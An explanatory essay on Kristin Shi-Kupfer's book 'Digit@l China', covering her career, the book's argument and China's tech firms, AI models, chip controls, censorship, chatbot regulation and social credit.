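# Kristin Shi-Kupfer's "Digit@l China": China as surveillance dictatorship and technology leader

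## What is the book, who wrote it and how was it received?

*Digit@l China: Überwachungsdiktatur und technologische Avantgarde* ("surveillance dictatorship and technological vanguard") is a 144-page German non-fiction book about the digitalisation of China. Kristin Shi-Kupfer, a sinologist and professor at the University of Trier, wrote the book, and C.H. Beck published it on 15 February 2023.

The subtitle of Kristin Shi-Kupfer's *Digit@l China* (2023) describes China as both a surveillance dictatorship (*Überwachungsdiktatur*) and a leader in technology (*Avantgarde*). According to the publisher, C.H. Beck, the West is bracing itself against attacks from the biggest digital surveillance dictatorship in the world, but also envies technical progress at which even Silicon Valley marvels. The notice for *Chinese-Language Online Discourses between Nationalism and Dissent*, a lecture Shi-Kupfer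 gave at the University of Jena in the winter of 2025/26, sums up the book's subject as China's "ambivalent role". The subtitle does not commit her to the stronger thesis that the two sides depend on each other, either because control helped to build the technology or because the technology makes so much control possible.

The party-state is behind both halves. The term means the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs, treated as one centre of power. China has ministries and courts like other countries, but the party directs them, and one person usually leads both party and state, as Xi Jinping does now and Hu Jintao did before him. Treating the two as one hides many disputes between offices, but it is useful when examining what political power does to private business. Summarising an earlier study that Shi-Kupfer wrote with Mareike Ohlberg, MERICS (2019) said that the state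 is the main force behind China's digital plans, which depend on the party, the government and private companies working closely together. According to its publisher, the book sets out to examine how far those companies also belong to the party-state.

### From Beijing correspondent to professor

Shi-Kupfer came to digital politics through research on religion and through journalism. According to the University of Trier's staff page, *Prof. Dr. Kristin Shi-Kupfer*, she studied sinology and political science from 1994 to 2001 in Trier, at Fudan University in Shanghai and at Henan University. In a 2019 interview with Désirée Meili, *I Was in Hong Kong During the Night of the Handover*, she said she deliberately spent her second year in Kaifeng, a smaller and more traditional city in Henan with almost no foreigners, because Shanghai was the modern, liberal, international part of the country.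 In 2009 she completed a doctoral thesis at the Ruhr University Bochum on spiritual and religious groups in China after 1978.

By then she was already a reporter. From 2007 to 2011 she worked in Beijing for the Austrian magazine *Profil*, the Protestant news agency epd and *Zeit online*, among others; MERICS's profile *Kristin Shi-Kupfer* also lists the broadcaster Deutsche Welle. She was therefore in Beijing during the years in which, according to the publisher's summary, the Chinese internet went from open to closed. Those years included the 2008 Beijing Olympics and the 2009 protests in Xinjiang.

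From 2013 until September 2020, Shi-Kupfer led research on politics, society and media at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a think tank in Berlin. In those years and shortly after, she published work on nearly every topic the publisher says the book covers. In 2017 she and several colleagues published a paper on how online pluralism challenges the party's official ideology. The study with Ohlberg followed in 2019, and a report with Rebecca Arcesati and others on China's platform economy and what it means for German industry came out in May 2020. An article with Yishu Mao on Chinese online debate about artificial intelligence and ethics appeared in 2021. The book may well differ from these earlier works, which have their own evidence.

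She has also advised people who deal with China in practice. According to MERICS, she has sat since 2019 on a Sino-German working group on digital business models, which two German federal ministries initiated. She also belongs to the "Just Peace" working group of Justitia et Pax, a German church commission.

The programme of the University of Trier (2021) announced a lecture by Shi-Kupfer on a related theme for February 2022, a year before the book came out. Its subject was the Chinese cultural sphere as a set of "digital pioneer societies" and what Germans could learn from them "(and what not)". She studied debates among people in China both before and after the book appeared. The poster for the University of Trier's *Dystopian Concerns and Engineered Excitement* (2024) advertised a talk on Chinese online debates about AI and ethics, and in MERICS's podcast *Public debates in China after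 the pandemic* she appears as one of two leaders of China Spektrum, a project that follows debates inside the country.

### The argument in the publisher's order

The summary C.H. Beck uses to offer the foreign rights presents the book's argument as a history. Sales texts simplify, and this one may not follow the order of the chapters, but it is quite clear about the sequence of events.

The story begins in the 1990s, when private technology companies grew quickly and became the drivers of China's digital economy. In this account, the party-state supported them from the start. The publisher names Baidu, which runs a search engine; Alibaba, which runs online shops and payment services; and Tencent, which makes games and the messaging app WeChat.

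Next comes imitation. The companies first adapted products and business models from overseas and then, in the publisher's account, went their own way.

Millions of Chinese people discovered discussion forums, games and blogs, where they could try out identities and exchange ideas. C.H. Beck adds that their enthusiasm for technology drowned out warnings about the destructive consequences of digitalisation and extensive misuse of data by the state. This differs from the more familiar story, in which people had a free internet and then the censors took it away. The China Project's *Our future tech dystopia begins in China* (2020), a review of another book, begins with that freer internet. In the late 1990s, a journalist at a Chinese state newspaper urged the reviewer to skip the paper and read its website, because the website was much more interesting. Shi-Kupfer described a similar period to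 Meili in 2019. She said people photographed or recorded local grievances on their phones and put them online, cases of pollution or unfair treatment suddenly became known across a region, and there was a lot of hope that pressure from below would move the authorities.

The publisher's account holds users partly responsible for what followed, because they liked the technology too much to listen to warnings. If Shi-Kupfer makes that case in the book, she is writing about consent as much as about repression, and her argument depends heavily on evidence of who gave the warnings, when they gave them, and whether people ignored them or censors made sure that few heard them.

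According to C.H. Beck's summary, the turn came "around the time of the summer Olympics" in 2008, when China's leaders began to restrict the international flow of data, blocked Twitter and Facebook, and invested systematically in domestic technology. In the interview with Meili, however, Shi-Kupfer said that the government had at first not paid much attention to social media, and that it banned the two sites after the 2009 protests in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang. The publisher's wording is loose enough to cover the difference of a year, but the two dates suggest different motives. Blocking the sites around the Olympics, alongside an investment programme, looks like industrial and political planning, while blocking them after Urumqi looks like a frightened response to what a crowd with phones could do. Shi-Kupfer added that the government discovered at the same moment how useful social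 media were for spreading its own story. Both motives can be true of different measures, but the later date is the better one for the blocking of Twitter and Facebook.

Finally, everything speeds up under Xi Jinping and what the publisher, C.H. Beck, calls the new "cold war" with the United States. C.H. Beck doesn't separate these two causes, but the distinction matters because a policy driven by great-power rivalry would probably outlast Xi, while one that depends on him might not.

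The publisher, C.H. Beck, draws three questions from this history and leaves the book to answer them: who the main players on China's digital path are today, how much they depend on the state, and what potential the new technologies hold for democratisation.

The publisher advertises the book as the "first comprehensive study" of a mixed group of engineers, programmers, hackers, bloggers, and people who campaign for civil rights or other causes. But with only 144 pages for half a dozen social groups, three large companies and thirty years of history, it seems more likely to be an overview than an academic study. The choice of groups is still interesting because it brings together people who write code and people who write protest posts, alongside the companies and the party-state.

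On dependence, the publisher writes that the private digital giants "cope with" overweening state power, which makes them sound like victims who get by. In the 2019 summary by MERICS, they sounded like partners. A company can be both, sometimes in the same year, and researchers are still studying how the two roles combine. Hendrix (2026), in *New Book Challenges Assumptions on Digital Governance in China*, introduces a study by Daniela Stockmann and Ting Luo that describes Tencent and Alibaba as essential partners of the Chinese state.

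Four years before the book, Shi-Kupfer was guarded about democratisation. She told Meili about the hopes for pressure from below in the past tense, then turned to facial recognition and to Xinjiang, where the authorities use tracking technology and apps to get into people's phones. She called this the worst example of what can be done. She said digitalisation as a whole had "a very complex impact on social change". So the third question was an open one for her, though she was hardly optimistic about it.

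Searches of the German press and academic journals turned up no reviews of the book or interviews about it, so it remains unclear how critics received it.

### Beside Strittmatter and Daum

German readers in 2023 could choose from other books on digital China, and two of them show what is particular about Shi-Kupfer's plan. The journalist Kai Strittmatter published *Die Neuerfindung der Diktatur* ("The reinvention of dictatorship") with Piper in 2018. According to its subtitle, it describes how China is building the digital surveillance state and thereby challenging "us". It did well enough to get an English translation, *We Have Been Harmonized*, and a revised second edition in 2020, which Thorben Pelzer reviewed for an academic journal together with two other German books on China's rise.

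Only three of the fifteen chapters in Strittmatter's *Die Neuerfindung der Diktatur* have digital technology in their titles, surprisingly few for a book about a digital state: one on how the party learned to love the internet, one on how artificial intelligence updates its rule, and one on big data and the scoring of citizens. Together they fill about 87 of 267 pages, a third of the book. The rest deals with how autocrats take over language, how terror and law complement each other, how propaganda works, why the people must forget, and how dictatorship bends the soul. Surveillance technology appears as the newest instrument of an old kind of rule. No chapter title mentions a company. The book does acknowledge the enthusiasm of the early years. The China Project quotes Strittmatter on the first years of Weibo, a microblogging service like Twitter, when "the free world had fallen into citizens'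 laps". But the chapters listed on the contents page move towards subjection, and then to China's influence on the world.

Timo Daum's *Big Data China*, by contrast, grew partly out of articles for outlets such as the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation, which is close to Germany's Left party. The Viennese publisher Mandelbaum published it in 2023, the same year as Shi-Kupfer's book. Daum (2023) treats China as a second centre of "digital capitalism", an economy in which companies build platforms, collect data from their users and turn the data into money. His six chapters cover the digital economy, state planning and experiment, the regulation of technology companies, data protection and social credit, technology policy, and the competition between systems. The chapter on technology policy is the longest, at 32 pages, and the one that includes social credit is the shortest, at 16.

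In his opening chapter, Daum tells much the same history as Shi-Kupfer's publisher, C.H. Beck, in which Chinese companies start as copies of American originals and then become independent of them. He puts the turning point at almost the same date but gives an economic reason for it. The financial crisis of 2008 exposed how heavily China depended on exports, so Hu Jintao promoted a domestic online shopping industry to remedy weak consumption, with private technology firms in a leading role. C.H. Beck points instead to the Olympics, and Shi-Kupfer to the unrest in Urumqi, which gives three accounts of why Chinese digital policy changed in 2008 and 2009. They are compatible, since export trouble explains the money for the platforms and unrest in Xinjiang explains the separate decision to ban Facebook.

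Daum is also the mildest of the three on censorship. He reports that the state blocks Western media and censors search results, but adds that Chinese censors also remove pornography, racism and depictions of violence, which Europeans would call content moderation. This is a fair point, but it does not address the blocking of Western media. To show a mood of technological optimism, he cites a study by Huawei, which sells the technology in question, and a survey by a British consultancy in which more than 90 per cent of young Chinese respondents named technology as what made them most hopeful about the future. Even allowing for Huawei's commercial interest and for the caution of people who answer surveys in a dictatorship, these figures fit the enthusiasm in C.H. Beck's summary better than the bent souls of Strittmatter's contents page. Daum also quotes the American journalist Zak Dychtwald,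 who says young Chinese people want freedom from the expectations of tradition more than freedom from the government.

Strittmatter wrote at length about China as a surveillance dictatorship, and Daum mostly about China as a technology leader. According to the publisher, Shi-Kupfer planned to cover both in a book about half as long as Strittmatter's. Judging by their chapter titles, neither Strittmatter nor Daum gives a central place to the people in between. Strittmatter gives seven pages to the few who refuse to go along with the lie, and Daum's chapters are about firms, plans and rules. Shi-Kupfer's book would have something of its own to add on the engineers, hackers and bloggers who may both build the system and evade it.

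## How did China become a technology leader under party control?

*China's Digital Rise* (Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg, 2019), a MERICS report for European readers published almost four years before Shi-Kupfer's book, describes how the state helped private technology companies and what it expected in return. It sets out the methods of co-option, in which the party-state uses money, protection, contracts and pressure to bind private firms to its goals.

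### Protection, money and patience

The party-state blocked or restricted foreign services, leaving their Chinese users to domestic competitors. According to Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg, this is how the party nurtured Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent.

Foreign money, however, was welcome. Chinese law limits foreign ownership of internet companies. To get around this, the companies set up holding companies abroad, often in the Cayman Islands, which had a contractual right to the profits of the Chinese businesses but didn't own them. Foreigners could then buy shares in the holding companies on a stock exchange in New York, and the Chinese companies raised billions of dollars this way. For years the authorities neither banned the arrangement nor clearly declared it legal, so Beijing could still challenge it.

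The state also funded technology companies and bought from them. Government "guidance funds" put public money into technologies that the plans favour. In 2018, the city of Tianjin announced the equivalent of 13.5 billion euros for artificial intelligence, when France had set aside 1.5 billion for the whole country. The telecommunications equipment makers Huawei and ZTE benefited most visibly from state funding and from public buyers who preferred them. In an exhibit on co-option, Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg also list tax deductions, easier bank loans, privileged access to public contracts, membership of a "national team" of chosen companies, and user data that helps firms improve their algorithms.

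Finally, officials helped companies by delaying regulation. Under the unofficial slogan "first develop, then regulate", they let companies bring products to market before anyone had written rules for them. Online shopping grew at double-digit rates, but companies undercut each other on prices, product quality and working conditions, and unregistered vendors sold counterfeits. "Digit@l China" counts lax enforcement and special exemptions as forms of co-option. This seems right, because a company that has grown large without rules depends on officials who could introduce them at any time.

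The same exhibit describes more direct controls. The party sets up committees inside companies, brings entrepreneurs into political bodies and presses firms to support its big projects. The state also buys "special management shares", stakes of only 1 or 2 per cent that can come with a say in how the company is run. In April 2021 a state-backed investor took 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, along with a board seat.

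A list of the party's means of control doesn't show how often officials use each one or how well it works. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg call the controls over the big platform companies "fairly effective" but don't measure their effect. They admit that party influence can be nearly impossible to trace among start-ups, venture capital funds, provincial governments and the military.

### Alibaba and Ant

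Jack Ma, a former English teacher, founded Alibaba with a group of friends in Hangzhou in 1999. Protection from foreign competition does not easily explain its early success. The American auction site eBay was free to operate in China and bought a local competitor. Alibaba's shopping site Taobao beat it by charging sellers nothing, and eBay closed its main Chinese site in 2006. Foreign capital mattered more than protection at this stage. Yahoo paid a billion dollars for a large stake in 2005, and in 2014 Alibaba raised 25 billion dollars in New York, at the time the largest share offering in history.

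Alibaba also provided something the state needed, a way to judge who could repay a loan. Luo explained to Hendrix that many Chinese people paid in cash and had no credit history, and that banks did not share their data. Alibaba's payment service, Alipay, made such judgments possible by recording what people bought and whether they paid. Ma moved Alipay into a separate company, later called Ant Group, which began to arrange loans. By mid-2020 the loans made through its apps totalled about 2.1 trillion yuan, or roughly 300 billion dollars. Ant kept only about 2 per cent of this on its own books. Banks and other investors supplied the rest and carried most of the risk, while Ant collected fees.

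Some officials were uneasy about Alibaba more than three years before the clash. In 2017 interviews, foreign experts who had helped draft China's e-commerce law told Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg that officials were very worried about the company's separate administrative structures, which included its own customs arrangements and security guards.

On 24 October 2020 Ma told a conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a "pawnshop" mentality and that regulators were stifling innovation. On 2 November the regulators summoned him and Ant's top managers, and published draft rules requiring online lenders to fund at least 30 per cent of each joint loan, which would have wrecked Ant's business model. On 3 November the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended Ant's listing, two days before trading was due to begin there and in Hong Kong. Ant had been about to raise more than 34 billion dollars, a world record.

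The antitrust authority began investigating Alibaba itself in December. In April 2021 it fined the company 18.2 billion yuan (about 2.8 billion dollars), or 4 per cent of its domestic sales in 2019, for forcing merchants to choose between Alibaba and its rivals. Ant had to reorganise under the central bank's supervision, and in January 2023 Ma gave up control of it.

This was probably both punishment for a speech and overdue regulation. The suspension came ten days after the speech, which is hard to attribute to chance, especially since the securities regulator had approved the listing in October. But a lender that passes 98 per cent of its loans on to others would worry a financial regulator anywhere, and European authorities also punish dominant platforms that tie merchants to themselves. A writer in China Books Review partly supports the view that regulation was overdue, arguing that the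 technology giants "went too far" when they moved from payments into financial services.

Alibaba's response to its fine shows this dependence most clearly. It accepted the fine at once and thanked the authorities in a public letter, whereas Google fought a 2017 European antitrust fine in court for seven years. Alibaba had beaten eBay without much help, so it did not owe its existence to the state, but it had no means of resisting once the state turned against it. Within two years its shares had lost more than two thirds of their value, partly because of a weak economy and fears of expulsion from American exchanges. But the party-state did not break Alibaba up or nationalise it. In February 2025 Xi invited Ma to a televised meeting with leading entrepreneurs, and Alibaba is now one of China's main developers of AI.

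### Passengers with some influence

Stockmann and Luo (2025), in *Governing Digital China*, think the Chinese state has less top-down control than the Ant affair suggests. Stockmann told Hendrix that command and control alone could not work, because the leadership wants a thriving digital economy as well as political stability. Luo added that officials don't know how to run a technology company.

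They call their alternative "popular corporatism". Luo compares it to a car with the government in the driver's seat and companies and citizens as passengers who influence the route. Companies have bargaining power because they hold the data and the expertise. Government offices have become their clients. For example, they ask Tencent or the microblogging company Sina Weibo how best to present the party's achievements in a province, and the company staff who advise them help shape the result. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg noticed a similar dependence in 2019, when the central government needed private companies to hand over data for its social credit plans.

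Citizens influence the system mainly by leaving platforms. Stockmann and Luo found in a nationally representative, face-to-face survey that the average internet user would prefer less censorship and takes steps to protect their privacy. When a platform falls below what they call the users' "bottom line", some people move to smaller and less controlled services. Companies sometimes anticipate this and adjust. But users have the least influence over WeChat, where they would need it most. By Stockmann's account, 99 per cent of Chinese internet users are on WeChat, and a person whose friends, payments and work are all in one app can't easily leave it.

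Timing also limits Stockmann and Luo's argument. They did their fieldwork between about 2015 and the start of the Covid pandemic, when the companies' bargaining power was at its height, just before Ant lost its listing. Their book has only a few remarks on the period since. The argument holds up well for everyday business, where the state needs advice, data and software that it can't produce itself. It explains much less about what happens when a company openly challenges the state, which can still force the company out.

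### Thirty thousand patents

By 2019 the system had produced impressive results. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg reported that China filed 30,000 AI patents in 2018, 2.5 times as many as the United States, which it had overtaken in 2015. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, had shaken Chinese policymakers by beating the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. In July 2017 the government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030.

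Patent counts are weak evidence of leadership, though. They include applications that examiners may reject, and they give a small variation on facial recognition the same weight as a new way of training models. Researchers also publish many of the most important AI methods as papers or keep them secret, rather than patent them. In China, local governments paid people to file, which made the counts less reliable. The national patent office told local governments to stop subsidising applications in January 2021. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg wrote of "quantitative leadership" and noted that such measures have limitations. They also reported that China had around 39,000 AI researchers, fewer than half as many as the United States.

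"Digit@l China" raised two larger doubts. The first was that tighter party control over private companies might eventually hurt innovation. The second was that government money might be wasted, since Chinese experts were already warning of an "AI bubble" caused by too much of it going to the wrong places. Both doubts were reasonable in 2019, but Chinese AI has kept advancing. Although nobody can know whether it would have advanced further with less control, the most successful models of recent years came out after the crackdown on Alibaba, several of them from young start-ups.

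### About three months behind

The best evidence that China is the "technological avantgarde" of the book's subtitle now comes from its AI models, which anyone can test. Chinese developers have specialised in open-weight models, publishing the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so that others can download, adapt and run the models on their own machines.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far open models trail closed ones. It takes each open model's score on a common index and finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. The best open model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, while the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released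 the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Three months is at the favourable end of the range of estimates. Epoch AI, a research group, found that open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests posted on the forum LessWrong, gives four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose questions are secret. That difference suggests that some developers tune their models to the public tests. American companies may also have stronger unreleased models, as Raschka points out, which would make the gap larger.

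China is closely behind in the strongest AI models, but it leads the United States in open models by about three months on Raschka's measure, and it also leads in the combination of quality and price. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Kimi cost half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, the only model that scored higher at the time on another widely used index.

Some American companies now use Chinese AI models. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb uses a customised version of Alibaba's Qwen to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another to summarise some 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash has used 25 families of Chinese models. Both companies told investigators from two committees of the US House of Representatives that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so the developers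 have so far gained influence but no income from these two users. DoorDash thought it would need six months to replace one model that it had built into a larger system, but said it could give up most of the others more easily.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, attributed the success of Chinese AI models to their price, adaptability and performance close to the best. It also claimed that much of their progress rests on American work. It said Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models in bulk, and trained their own models to reproduce the same abilities. The Republican chairmen want money for an American alternative, so they have a reason to stress the threat. If they are right, the copying helps explain why Chinese models are close behind American ones but haven't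 overtaken them. Chinese AI companies would then be repeating the first stage of C.H. Beck's history of the platforms, in which companies imitated others before going their own way.

The committee's description of the finances closely resembles the 2019 exhibit. It says the leading developers make heavy losses and survive on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power. Luo also told Hendrix that today's AI funds resemble the internet fund the state used to pick winners about a decade ago.

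### The chips

Money has been much less effective with chips. Technological self-reliance, meaning making core technologies without foreign suppliers, has been central to Chinese planning for years, but Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg wrote in 2019 that China's attempts to end its dependence on foreign semiconductors had failed. Chinese chip experts blamed funding that pushed too hard for quick sales. In 2018, a temporary American export ban forced ZTE to halt its main operations and nearly bankrupted it.

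The dependence has lasted. In 2022 Washington began to restrict exports of the most advanced chips from Nvidia, the American company whose processors most AI developers use. Chinese firms got round the restrictions by renting computing power in foreign data centres and by obtaining smuggled chips. Renting was legal because, as an investor explained in China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), the controls applied to where a chip went, not who used it. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power of more than 1.5 gigawatts, more than a large nuclear reactor produces, ended up in China.

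Since 19 November 2026, data centres outside the United States have needed an American licence to provide Chinese customers with significant computing power, which has largely closed the rental route. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that such centres supplied about 30 per cent of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China", and Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its plans for new data centres.

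Chinese factories can't make up the shortage of chips soon. SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker, is running at 98 per cent of capacity, and buyers such as the AI company DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. But the shortage is also partly a result of Beijing's own choices. According to Kok and colleagues, the authorities urged firms to buy Chinese chips and withheld approval for about 600,000 Nvidia H200 processors waiting in Hong Kong. The H200 is less powerful than the chips Washington still bans, but Chinese developers would have had plenty of use for it. In this case the harm from party control can be measured, and the leadership seems willing to accept it now for the sake of independence later.

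Whether this works depends on how quickly Chinese chips improve. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, cites analysts who say that tighter American controls could partly limit access to computing power, but that demand for affordable AI services in China could speed up the move to domestic chips. Even this article reports a forecast from the American broadcaster CNBC that the gap between the best American and Chinese models could widen through 2027. An analyst at the investment bank Maybank told Kok and colleagues that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu would cope best with the shortage because they had invested early in data centres at home. Start-ups like Moonshot, which built the model closest to the American frontier, would have to rent computing power from these rivals.

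## What do surveillance, censorship and social credit do, and what can people still say?

A Chinese AI start-up needs official approval before it can offer a chatbot to the public, and officials check how the chatbot handles politics. This check is a recent addition to a much older censorship system. The party-state also blocks foreign websites, Chinese platforms delete content, and the party-state promotes or plants content to steer public debate, a practice known as opinion guidance.

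### Blocking, deleting and steering

The Great Firewall blocks banned sites by filtering China's international connections. It can answer a request for a site with a false address, drop all traffic to the site's servers, or detect the site's name in the request and cut the connection. A virtual private network (VPN) gets around the filters by sending traffic through an encrypted tunnel to a computer abroad. But many people don't seem to miss what the firewall blocks. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet. Nearly half never used it, and almost none of the others looked at foreign news sites until the researchers gave them an incentive to. After that, many kept reading them.

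Shi-Kupfer was right that the lasting blocks on Twitter and Facebook followed the unrest in Urumqi. They began in July 2009, within days of the riots. The authorities had already blocked Twitter on 2 June, two days before the twentieth anniversary of the Tiananmen massacre. During the 2008 Olympics, they had unblocked several foreign news sites after visiting journalists complained.

Within China, online platforms carry out most of the censorship. Chinese law makes them liable for what users post, so they employ reviewers and use software to remove forbidden content. In 2017 the internet regulator extended this liability to private chat groups. According to Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg, group administrators became responsible for what members wrote, and providers had to store user data for six months and introduce credit scoring. The rules define "illegal content" so broadly that nobody knows exactly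 what is forbidden. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg see this as a way to foster self-censorship. The vagueness probably makes companies even more cautious than users, since a platform loses little by deleting a harmless post but may lose its licence if it leaves up something illegal.

Censors don't remove all criticism of the government. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts downloaded millions of posts from almost 1,400 Chinese sites before censors could delete them, then checked which ones had disappeared. They reported that censors concentrated on posts about protests and other collective action, even posts that supported the government, and left a lot of harsh criticism of officials online. They collected their data before Xi Jinping tightened the rules, so people can probably say less now.

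The same researchers later studied leaked emails from a local propaganda office and estimated that the party-state plants about 448 million social media posts a year. Chinese users call the writers the "fifty-cent party", after a rumour that they earn half a yuan per post, but most turned out to be government employees. They rarely argued with critics and mostly praised China, or changed the subject when trouble seemed likely.

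### What a chatbot may say

The Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, six months after Shi-Kupfer's book came out. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company that only develops a model or uses it internally is exempt. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites people to subvert state power or undermines national unity. If a service can influence public opinion, the provider must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator. An April 2023 draft required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer of a language model could guarantee. The final version only requires providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy.

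A technical standard from February 2024 describes how chatbots are tested. The developer assembles at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions sampled from a separate forbidden list. But it may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those sampled from a list of permitted questions, some of which concern China's political system and history. To satisfy the regulator, a chatbot therefore has to discuss politics in an acceptable way rather than simply avoid it, so the tests serve opinion guidance as much as censorship.

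These rules constrain open-weight models less once the models are used outside China. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions about subjects such as Tiananmen. A foreign company that uses a Chinese model without such retraining also gets any political slant the model's developers trained into it.

### Social credit without a single score

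MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, published after Shi-Kupfer had left the institute, said that individuals would not get a general social credit score and that the original plan had not included one. In the popular picture, every Chinese citizen has a single national score, which rises with good deeds and falls with jaywalking. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg came fairly close to this picture in 2019, when they wrote that individuals and organisations "are to be assigned a score" from many sources of data. But they also made clear that the system did not yet exist as a whole. It consisted of more than 40 fragmented local government pilots and numerous commercial ones, which "could become" a comprehensive instrument for steering behaviour.

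The largest part of the social credit system concerns companies. Authorities keep a file on each company under an identification number. The file contains its registration details, permits, penalties, irregularities, and any entries on blacklists or on "red lists" of well-behaved firms. Foreign companies in China have files too, but party organisations are exempt.

Courts and government agencies keep the blacklists. In the 28 model cities that MERICS examined, just over 700,000 people and companies were on a blacklist, equivalent to 0.5 per cent of the population. Between 70 and 90 per cent of entries were for refusing to pay a debt or fine that the person or company could afford. A debtor on the court list can't buy air tickets or seats on high-speed trains. The punishment can be out of proportion to the offence. One company was blacklisted for not paying a fine of 600 yuan (less than 100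 dollars), while others were put on the same list for defaulting on billions.

Some local pilots did give ordinary people points. SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, from a Stanford research centre, describes a north-eastern city of a million people, under the pseudonym "Meritown", where a 2019 regulation set out how to score residents. But that year, according to The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?*, the central planning agency ordered cities to use points only for rewards. MERICS compares the remaining municipal scores to airline loyalty programmes. Participation was voluntary, and only about 5 per cent of people in Xiamen and 15 per cent in Hangzhou had activated an account. Officials often kept the data in Excel worksheets.

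Commercial scores are separate from the official social credit system. Through Sesame Credit, Alibaba's affiliate Ant rewards customers it rates as trustworthy. The authorities at first planned to involve the technology companies in the official system, then excluded them because they feared side effects and a backlash. Sesame Credit became so widespread that foreigners often mistook it for the government's system, which helps explain the belief that there is a single score.

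Since then, the party-state has moved towards a unified credit system for companies. Xinhua's *China enhances social credit system to boost high-quality development* (2025) reports that the national platform holds 80.7 billion records from 180 million business entities. According to Zumholz's *Comprehensive Score* (2025), a national standard for an overall compliance rating took effect in June 2025. Under the State Council's *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (2026), government departments are in principle to grade companies from A to D at least once a year, and a company with a D overall can't receive an A in its own industry. Industry regulators must also clear up local company ratings that don't follow the national rules for their sector by the end of 2026.

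The party-state has instead limited how social credit applies to individuals. Yuzhong District's *Notice Forwarding the Opinions on Improving the Social Credit System* (2026) reproduces a guideline that the party leadership and the central government issued in March 2025. Under the guideline, local authorities may rate individuals as a basis for rewards, but the ratings must not include private information or information unrelated to credit. Penalties that take away rights need a legal basis. The guideline also calls for a national social credit law, which would make such limits firmer. The government published a draft in November 2022, but in January 2026 NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* still listed the law as not enacted.

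The unification that Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg thought possible is well under way for companies but has not happened for citizens. Voluntary local scores can still become part of daily life. In an article on Fujian's new social credit regulation, Fujian Daily (2026) reported that 999,000 people in Xiamen had signed up to use their score at public hospitals. The score gives them a credit line there and spares them from paying deposits and queuing repeatedly at the cashier. That is almost five times the total number of people who had activated the score in MERICS's earlier count. Nobody has to join, but a reward that saves sick people hours of waiting is harder to turn down than most loyalty points.

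Social credit can also affect what people say because, as MERICS points out, it serves to enforce all laws, including those on censorship. The city of Anqing blacklisted someone for "causing panic" with a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected Covid patient. In Inner Mongolia, officials threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of school in protest at compulsory teaching in Mandarin. The 2025 guideline calls for a new list of serious offenders on the internet, and for closer credit supervision of livestreamers and people who run their own news accounts. It bans the use of private data in personal ratings but does not rule out punishing speech that breaks the law.

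Police surveillance is more intrusive than any of this. MERICS calls social credit the least digitised of China's monitoring projects and distinguishes it from camera networks such as Skynet and Sharp Eyes, and from the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered that platform's police app for *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) and found that the app prompted officers to investigate people for behaviour as ordinary as using too much electricity or avoiding their neighbours. Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (2025) noted that the new guideline did not introduce a comprehensive score, but did not improve protection from state control either.

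### Arguing about AI on WeChat and Zhihu

In *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China*, published online in 2021 and in print in 2023, Mao and Shi-Kupfer (2021) studied what people can still say in public about such technology. They searched two platforms for "AI ethics" and "AI morality" in posts up to the end of 2020. On WeChat, they searched public accounts, where people and organisations publish articles for subscribers, and found 1,173 posts. They kept 395 after removing duplicates, advertisements, plain news reports and posts without text. On Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, they narrowed 1,123 threads to 124 questions with three answers each, or 372 posts.

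Researchers wrote 47.1 per cent of the WeChat articles, while the media and the technology industry each wrote about 18 per cent. The most prolific account belonged to the research institute of Tencent, which owns WeChat. On Zhihu, members of the general public wrote 65.3 per cent of the posts. Government bodies and party media rarely appeared as authors on either platform, at least under their own names.

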